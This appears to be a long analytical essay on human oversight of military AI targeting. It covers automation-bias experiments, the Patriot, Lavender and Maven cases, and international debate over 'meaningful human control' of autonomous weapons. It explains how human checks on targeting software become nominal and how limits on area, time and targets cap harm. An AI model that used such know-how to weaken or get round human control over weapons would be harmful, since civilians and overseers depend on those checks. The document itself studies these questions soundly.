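Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

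People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched in an estimated 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

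The advice was often correct, so switching was not always a mistake. These figures therefore show who is most open to an AI's advice, not how many errors the advice causes.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the errors directly. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though participants didn't know this. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

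| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of their answers even when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, their confidence ratings averaged 66% among people who kept their answer after a disagreement and 49% among those who reversed it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should test people with relevant expertise.

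A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the aircraft task to 236 future officers, all cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

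The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. The 45% figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include rounds in which people had agreed with the AI from the start.

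The study can't establish whether military training explains why the cadets did better, because the cadets were also volunteers, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the software raised no alarm.

The cadets and even the public resisted bad advice far better than Holbrook's participants did, though the gap is smaller than the raw percentages suggest because the two studies count errors differently. One likely reason for the gap is that people in the aircraft task could look at the evidence again. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the final image, but the extra time was of little use because the symbol was no longer there to check.

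People's own accounts are more reassuring, but they are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none reported following the adviser blindly.

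Supervisors may also become less careful when software is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Over a battlefield with 250 vehicles of each kind, only about one in 49 of the example drone's flags is wrong. An analyst might approve dozens of tanks in a row before the first tractor appears, and by then may have stopped looking closely.

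### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working.

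According to the inquiry summary that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and was trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew knew less than it should have about other aircraft in the area. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

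The crew therefore had a minute to decide and almost no independent information to check the label against. Looking harder at the screen would not have revealed that the symbol was an aircraft. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Because people had written the computer's rules, investigators could trace the fault afterwards, which would be difficult with a neural network, but the system was still opaque to the crew when they had to decide.

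On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready, without realising that they were in automatic mode and would fire at once. Nobody decided to shoot, even though a person was present and giving orders.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on how the Patriot was developed. Ding argues that the army's users and its software contractors had too little contact while the system was in development, which made the crews likely to fail. If Ding is right, disciplining or retraining the crews would have left the main cause in place.

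In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examine 28 air-defence systems and several of their best-known failures. They argue that the Patriot is not a special case and that decades of automation have left operators with a role that is often meaningless in practice. Hawley (2017), who led the US Army's work after the shootdowns on keeping Patriot operators vigilant, warns in *Patriot Wars* that the job left for humans can be hard to prepare for and perform. Scharre told Breaking Defense that nobody can reasonably be expected to "do nothing 99 percent of the time, and then leap in".

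A human check can add errors as well as remove them, because people can reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement instead.

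### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of rubber-stamping is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data about known militants, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. The article also quotes a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that describes a similar system without naming Lavender. The book's examples of clues that someone is a militant include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

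The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. To confirm the identity of a suspected junior militant, officers only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

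Twenty seconds may be long enough to tell whether a voice on a recording is male. But the officers described other common mistakes, such as marking a man with the same name as a militant, a police officer with similar patterns of communication, or a relative who had been given a militant's phone. Checking for a male voice could not catch any of these mistakes if the person was male.

The 90% figure did not necessarily apply to later lists either. One officer recalled that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold normally adds more doubtful cases, so the army would have needed a new sample to know the new error rate. Even if the whole list had been 90% accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

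A fuller check would have taken longer, but it was possible. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could complete in 19 days. One of the officers argued that junior militants were not worth that effort in wartime. Another trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but the army could have known whether Lavender did better only by comparing its errors with those of analysts on the same cases.

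The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. Its statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The statement says army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

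This conflict may arise partly because officers can skip a check that the directives require. The conflicting accounts of what Lavender does are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine also obtained a 2023 lecture in which a different Israeli commander described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The commander was discussing its use in 2021, but the description closely resembles the officers' account of Lavender.

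*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems, though the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that operators had only seconds to check each target. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they suggest that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Both explanations could be true, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate may also decide that longer checks are unnecessary.

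According to the officers, their superiors asked them to treat Lavender's selections much like orders and pressed them for more targets. If so, automation bias is only part of the problem, because an analyst may follow such an instruction without trusting the software too much. Training in scepticism would not give that analyst permission to refuse.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By mid-October the government had still not admitted it, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on Minab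 School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

American forces' wide use of Maven to speed up targeting in the war is also well documented, but Maven's part in this strike is much less certain. The main allegation comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who described a series of preventable failures to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the investigation, lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven.

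Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir and the officials could both be right. If Maven accurately displayed an old record that listed the site as military, the software worked as designed. The staff still relied on Maven too much if they approved the strike without checking whether the record was current.

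The public evidence does not establish whether that is what happened, whether Maven proposed the building or only displayed a target that people had chosen earlier, or what the person who approved the strike saw and for how long. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

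The Pentagon could answer many of these questions. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress pressed it to release the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

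One strike cannot show whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm. But the burden of proof is on those who claim that the software protects civilians. Palantir has an interest in making that claim, and in November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company was newly emphasizing civilian protection.

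### Why armies keep a person in the process

The Patriot, Lavender and Maven all had a person somewhere between the software and the weapon, partly because an attacker's legal duties apply to people, not programs. Whether a quick approval amounts to control over the attack is a separate dispute.

Keeping a person in the approval process is also reassuring, and it need not take long. The Israeli commander who wrote the book about a system like Lavender calls people a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets, but promises that the decision to attack will remain human. An army can ease the bottleneck and still require human approval by shortening the check. It can then truthfully claim that a person approved every strike, even if hardly any approvals involved a real chance of refusal.

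Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers hand control back to a human when they don't know what else to do, even if the human may have no chance of success. The human then has to deal with the cases that the software handles worst, often with the least time to respond.

Human supervisors sometimes know things that the software does not. An analyst may have read that morning that a barracks has become a clinic, or may recognise a playground that the network was not trained to detect. Human supervision is valuable because of this extra knowledge, so an army that wants a useful check has to give supervisors access to such information and time to apply it.

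### Training, time and a second source

Better training would probably help, especially if it covers the software's mistakes. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had been trained on generic threats instead of how to recognise false alarms. The West Point results are also encouraging, because cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The young people from the general public made almost no distinction. An army can use this sensitivity by telling analysts how well the software performed in trials and in which conditions it failed.

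Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to think by making them deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or by showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiments, participants had already committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most then abandoned it, which gives some reason for caution. Forming an opinion first is more likely to help when the person has good evidence for it.

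A second source helps a supervisor catch errors only if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, six because of an outdated database and four because a network mislabelled recent pictures. An analyst who checks the pictures against the same database might catch three of the network's four mistakes but none of the other six, leaving seven. If the analyst also has a new image of every site and catches eight of the ten, two remain. Having a second analyst sign off after consulting the old database would add little protection.

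A Patriot crew facing a missile may have neither the time nor the aircraft to get new images. Planners usually have more time to check a building, because it doesn't move. If they chose the Minab site before the war, as armies often do with fixed targets, they could have looked for signs of a school before the first day's rush began. The need for speed in missile defence is therefore a poor reason to rush the check of a building.

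Armies can also measure how often their analysts catch mistakes. Airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to luggage scans, and an army could likewise plant known mistakes among the proposed targets in exercises. By the same calculation used for error-free weapons tests, an analyst who catches 60 planted mistakes in a row probably misses fewer than 5% of mistakes like those. The planted mistakes would have to be as subtle as real ones, and analysts may be more alert if they suspect a test.

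A commander can use ordinary approval records to find out that an analyst is missing mistakes before an accident happens. If sampling shows that 10% of the software's proposals are wrong, but an analyst rejects only 1% of all proposals, that analyst is catching at most one mistake in ten. This check depends on staff not being penalized for rejecting targets.

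## What counts as meaningful human control

An analyst with 20 seconds and no second source of information takes part in an attack but has little influence over it. Campaigners, scholars and governments have argued since 2013 about how much more a person must contribute. Many of them use the term "meaningful human control" for the standard that people must have enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. Opaque software makes the argument harder to settle, because people can influence a weapon they don't understand, for example by switching it off.

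### Where the phrase came from

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in a 2013 report on UK policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit it with the first use, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, cite an article on robotic warfare that used the phrase a decade earlier. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over "individual attacks", which is more demanding than control over a weapon in general. An army that stores and maintains its drones and decides where to send them has general control over them, but it may not know what a particular drone will strike.

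The phrase "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the first talks in Geneva in May 2014. Part of its appeal was that governments could agree on it without first deciding where automation ends and autonomy begins.

Horowitz and Scharre noticed that supporters of meaningful human control wanted two different things. Some saw it as a way to ensure that people use weapons in line with the existing law of war. Others wanted a new requirement that would make a weapon illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it, even if it complied with every existing rule. Governments are still divided on this.

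### Four accounts of control

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the 2016 talks, start from two premises. It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. They then list what increases control:

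- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings
- a person who acts while that information is still current, and some means of intervening in time
- accountability afterwards

These are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes leave the decision about how much of each is enough to the political process. Their condition on intervention is looser than it sounds, because another system or process may intervene instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off that ends a mission after ten minutes might therefore count.

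Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. They hold that this pilot has meaningful control, so any usable definition has to allow for such cases. They set three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Operators must also have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Engineers must design and test the weapon so that people can control it, and the armed forces must train its operators properly. These conditions do not require a person to choose each target or to watch the weapon until impact.

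The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to destroy tanks but spare ambulances, the weapon has to behave differently when it encounters an ambulance. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A weapon that fires only when a soldier presses a button could fail both conditions, and a weapon could still meet both hours after its last contact with a human.

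Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three tasks: to stop a faulty weapon from hitting civilians, to remain accountable, and to make the moral decision about life and death. They doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. Instead they use a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
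| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals that people set beforehand |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be enough if planners had already chosen the target and an operator only had to confirm that nothing important had changed. Level 4 might be enough for a system like the Phalanx that defends an occupied site or vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider Level 5 incompatible with meaningful control. They also want a higher level of control over weapons that loiter, swarm or learn, because these are harder to predict.

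### How much a person must understand

Amoroso and Tamburrini set the most demanding standard for what operators must understand. They say operators must receive information about the machine's data processing in a form they can understand, and an explanation of why the machine recommends an action or is about to take it. They wrote in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not provide this, and concluded that weapons without it were incompatible with meaningful control. They acknowledged that defences that must react in a split second might need a special rule. For example, the display could use colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile.

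This requirement applies at every level of the scale. Maven is at Level 2 because a person picks the target, but it relies on neural networks to label what that person sees. If nobody can explain the labels, Maven would seem to fail the requirement too. This result is severe, but it follows from the idea that a person can't control an attack by choosing among options they don't understand.

Roff and Moyes also want users to be able to question a system about its goals and reasoning. They treat transparency as one of several things that increase control, so very predictable behaviour could presumably make up for some opacity.

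Horowitz and Scharre argue that an operator needs to understand a weapon only well enough to use it lawfully. An operator could meet this standard even if nobody knew which features the network relies on, as long as tests had established how it behaves where the army plans to use it. The commander of the example drone would know enough to use it over an empty desert, but not in the town, where its error rate is so uncertain.

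Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require anyone to follow a network's calculations either, but their tracking condition can reveal a fault that doesn't show in a test score. The networks trained on the MSTAR radar images gave the right labels, but partly because of the grass around each vehicle, a reason the researchers did not share. Tracking depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, so engineers have to change the circumstances to check it. They could move a tank onto different grass, or put a civilian lorry where the tank had been, and see whether the label changes with the vehicle or with the ground.

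The campaigners' demand is fairly modest. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. Most drivers have a functional understanding of their cars. They know that brakes work badly on ice, though they may know nothing about the chemistry of rubber. Such an understanding is harder to gain of a neural network, because often nobody knows which conditions will make it work badly.

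### What governments mean by judgement and control

The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". The Pentagon's 2012 directive called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note, the American delegation added that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" suits every context. This wording is easier to reconcile with autonomous weapons than a demand for control, because an officer can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon that nobody can steer or recall afterwards.

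At the expert group's final session, the American delegation said the group had "never agreed on the terminology of human control", according to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September 2026. It argued that automated controls had carried out human judgements for decades. That afternoon it named three measures that the rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It wanted states to provide for intervening in an attack or deactivating a weapon only "to the extent feasible".

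Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of the words "appropriate level" from the text. It told the meeting that the level of control should always be sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. The difference matters when time is short. The American delegation said that how much a commander can assess depends partly on the time available. On the campaigners' view, a commander who doesn't have time for a sufficient assessment should not launch the weapon.

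Pakistan distinguishes judgement from control most clearly. Its delegation explained that judgement determines what the law requires and control makes that judgement effective, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon. Suppose a commander judges that striking the radar truck would be unlawful while a bus full of passengers is beside it. The commander has control only if they can delay or divert the weapon, or have already restricted it so that it will not attack there. Pakistan's examples of control include limiting the area and duration of a mission, setting the target profile and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. In a written submission, Pakistan also argued that the law of war relies on judgement and sensitivity to context, which are hard for AI systems to replicate.

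Türkiye supports human control as a policy but denies that customary law requires it. It asked the chair to restore a sentence stating that control need not be constant and direct. Few delegations disagreed with that sentence, and Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC all accepted the point. The main disagreement was over what people must still be able to do after launching a weapon.

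### Why the order of the words mattered

Sweden and Belgium reminded the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) that many states had wanted "meaningful human control" and had already compromised. The group's December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and later versions dropped "context-appropriate". The chair then proposed "control and human judgment" because some delegations found the wording unclear when "human" came directly before "control".

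In the phrase "human judgement and control", the word "human" can describe both nouns, but in the new version it describes only judgement. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army may need. For example, a software boundary that stops a drone from leaving its area is a control, even though no person enforces it at the time.

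Pakistan replied that people take all such measures, including drawing the boundary, and that the new wording could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise wanted "human" linked to both words. Finland then described something close to what Pakistan feared. It noted that with every weapon, people at some point can no longer call off an attack, but said that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still do so. That could be a valuable safety feature, but if the network that misclassified a builder's van as a tank also controls whether the weapon aborts, it will probably repeat the mistake.

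Egypt objected to placing "control" before "judgement". It argued that judgement comes first and control puts it into effect, so the new phrase might allow a system to meet the standard through technical controls alone. A drone that stays inside its area and switches off on time is technically under control, even if nobody has judged whether the area contains anything it may lawfully attack. China considered judgement to be part of control, but was also willing to return to the older wording.

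To balance the change, the chair added a sentence that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack would be lawful. Israel objected that this was too demanding. Norway, Pakistan and New Zealand worried that it required too little, because a state might claim that a decision before launch was enough. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole.

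Ireland proposed instead that people must retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would be lawful, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to react, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Germany and Finland wanted to delete the quoted phrase for similar reasons. Norway read it more narrowly, to mean that people must be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires one.

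Norway's reading fits the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For weapons that cannot receive messages, it leaves open whether an army may use them only where no new judgement is likely to be necessary, or whether the duty lapses after launch because nobody can then call off the attack. Sari (2026) argues that the related duty to verify targets applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects, so a commander cannot fully discharge it when activating the weapon. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law and picking out the individual target. With Harpy, people can do much of this beforehand, including deciding that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but the weapon picks out the individual radar.

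The reversed phrase, "control and human judgment", remained. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in a statement for the record, shortly before delegates met to adopt their report, that references to the phrase set no new legal standard. It also understood them not to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### A radar hunter and a drone that targets people

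Suppose an army sends a Harpy over a stretch of coast for an hour. The army's intelligence officers have found two enemy air-defence radars there and no civilian transmitter that would match the target profile. The army also has a small drone that searches a village and attacks anyone its neural network classifies as carrying a rifle. In both cases the commander chooses the place and time, and nobody can intervene after launch. The table applies each account, and the ICRC's proposed rules, to the two weapons.

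| Account | Harpy over the coast | Drone in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fairly strong control, if the mission is short | Weak control, because the network is opaque and hard to predict |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Meaningful control, if the commander knows enough about the coast | No meaningful control, because the commander cannot ensure that attacks are lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Meaningful control, as long as a matching signal means a lawful target | No meaningful control, because a rifle shape is a poor guide to who is fighting |
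| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No meaningful control (Level 5) | No meaningful control (Level 5, and nobody can explain its choices) |
| ICRC | Allowed, within limits | Banned |

The disagreement over Harpy is about whether a person must confirm the individual target. Opacity has little to do with it, because Harpy's operators know what sets it off. If the enemy drove one of the radars up to a school after launch, Harpy would still attack it, since the signal would be the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a person to check before the strike, while Horowitz and Scharre would allow the commander to assess that risk before launch. Horowitz and Scharre's approach seems reasonable if both radars are fixed to an uninhabited headland, but much less convincing if they are on trucks in a populated area, where the commander's information may be out of date within minutes.

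None of these accounts supports sending the second drone into the village, but they differ on a better drone. Suppose engineers replace the network with software that anyone can understand, and tests show that it almost never mistakes another object for a rifle. Roff and Moyes would then have the transparency they want. Horowitz and Scharre might accept the drone along a front line with no civilians, if the commander could also ensure that it would spare surrendering soldiers. The drone would still fail the tracking condition if it attacked a wounded soldier holding a rifle. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a human decision about each person, even in a desert or on the high seas.

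The ICRC would ban even the improved drone. In its August working paper, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire such weapons. It would allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely to be civilian at the moment of the strike. An air-defence radar seldom changes its purpose, unlike a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned.

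Under the American approach, neither weapon is unlawful as a type, but the commander would have to assess the expected effects of each attack and take steps to limit civilian harm. A conscientious commander might reach the same conclusions as Horowitz and Scharre, but another might accept a good test score as sufficient.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, meaningful human control could become "an empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem. A government could endorse the principle without changing its practices.

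However, the law of war already depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". No formula gives the number of civilian deaths that would be excessive, but lawyers can still recognise clear violations. Ukraine told the expert group that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided states choose it "with our eyes open". It also cited the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used to judge what attackers should have anticipated. That standard became clearer as judges applied it to real cases. There is no comparable body of cases on human control over autonomous weapons, and one will not develop quickly if armies keep their targeting records secret.

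States can make "meaningful human control" more precise by attaching specific duties to it. The draft before the group in September would require people in a responsible chain of command to assess an attack's legality and to be able to limit the weapon's effects and deactivate it in time. It would also bar the weapon from substantially changing its mission without a human's authorisation. An investigator could use orders, logs and interviews to check whether these duties were met, for instance by asking what area the commander set and whether the operator could name anything likely to fool the weapon.

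Delegations disagreed about whether states had to take these measures. Israel wanted the text to state that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. South Korea and India also regarded them as examples, while Ireland insisted that they were mandatory. Egypt complained that the list did not specify who had to carry them out. The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already general, since they set no maximum area or duration, and that making them optional would leave them meaningless. If states may choose freely from the list, the charge of vagueness is largely justified.

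### Control in name only

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better procedures can preserve meaningful control over such weapons. People in a digital targeting system see the battlefield through its screens and work at its pace, so the technology shapes the judgement that is supposed to restrain it. If so, a legal requirement for human control could do harm by letting a government describe an attack as humanly controlled, and therefore legitimate, even though the person involved never had a real chance to judge it.

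The officers' accounts of Lavender strongly support this argument. But the West Point cadets, who could check an AI's advice against other evidence, usually resisted it when it was wrong. People do not always lose their judgement when they use software, and armies can change the screens, the pace and the information that users receive. Schwarz's argument is therefore more persuasive against a weak requirement for human control than against human control itself. Roff and Moyes already hold that a person who presses "fire" without understanding why is not exercising meaningful control. The danger is that states will adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" without requiring that understanding.

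Belgium pointed out that the draft let "a human" authorise a substantial change to a weapon's mission without specifying which human. Under that wording, an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change the weapon proposed while knowing nothing about the battle. Belgium suggested "a human operating the system" instead. Nigeria similarly wanted to rule out "nominal or ineffective human involvement". One way to do so would be to count an approval as control only if the person was free to refuse and had enough information to know when they should.

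### When the machine is more accurate

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and can take more risks before they shoot. If a machine made fewer mistakes than people, a rule requiring human control could lead to more deaths.

Whether requiring human control would increase or reduce mistaken attacks depends on what the person does. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks a machine would strike civilians by mistake 20 times, and people choosing the targets themselves would do so 40 times. Requiring people to choose the targets would then cause 20 more mistaken attacks. But if the machine proposes targets and a person can only veto them, the person cannot cause additional ones. A supervisor who catches half of the machine's errors would reduce them to 10, and one who approves everything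 would leave them at 20. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had more than a veto, because it could decide that an aircraft was hostile and attack it.

A veto can still lead to deaths by delaying a defence. Suppose an enemy fires 40 rockets at a town whose automatic defence stops 90% of them, and 4 get through. If a person had to approve each interception, and a quarter of the approvals came too late, the defence would stop only 27 rockets and 13 would get through. The nine additional rockets might kill far more people than the approvals could save. This is a good reason to accept Amoroso and Tamburrini's position, which allows a person to supervise such a defence without approving each shot.

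The objection has less force against Horowitz and Scharre, who don't require a person to approve each strike. It is more serious for anyone who believes a moral agent must make every decision to kill. They can consistently hold that view even if it leads to more deaths, but they should acknowledge those deaths. Those who want human control only because it protects civilians should be willing to give up individual approval if the machine protects civilians better without it. To find out whether it does, an army would have to compare the machine alone, its analysts alone, and the two together on the same cases, in conditions like those it expects in combat.

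## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

An army can cap the damage an autonomous weapon does when it goes wrong by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. No one has to explain how the weapon's software picks a target to set these limits. Similarly, an electrician can fit a household fuse without predicting what will cause a fault, because the fuse melts whenever the current gets too high.

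According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described such limits in June 2020 as one of three kinds of control over autonomous weapons. The expert group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS) called on states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of separate attacks. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapon and a ban on significantly changing its mission parameters without human involvement.

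### What each limit caps

Suppose the army restricts the example drone to tanks. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British organisation Article 36, points out that a shorter list of targets leaves fewer civilian vehicles that resemble something on it. But the drone applies the list with the same network that mistakes a ladder for a gun, and it will attack whatever that network classifies as a tank. A restriction on targets is therefore only as reliable as the weapon's ability to recognise them. It is much more reliable in Harpy, which needs a matching radar signal and will ignore a van that doesn't transmit one.

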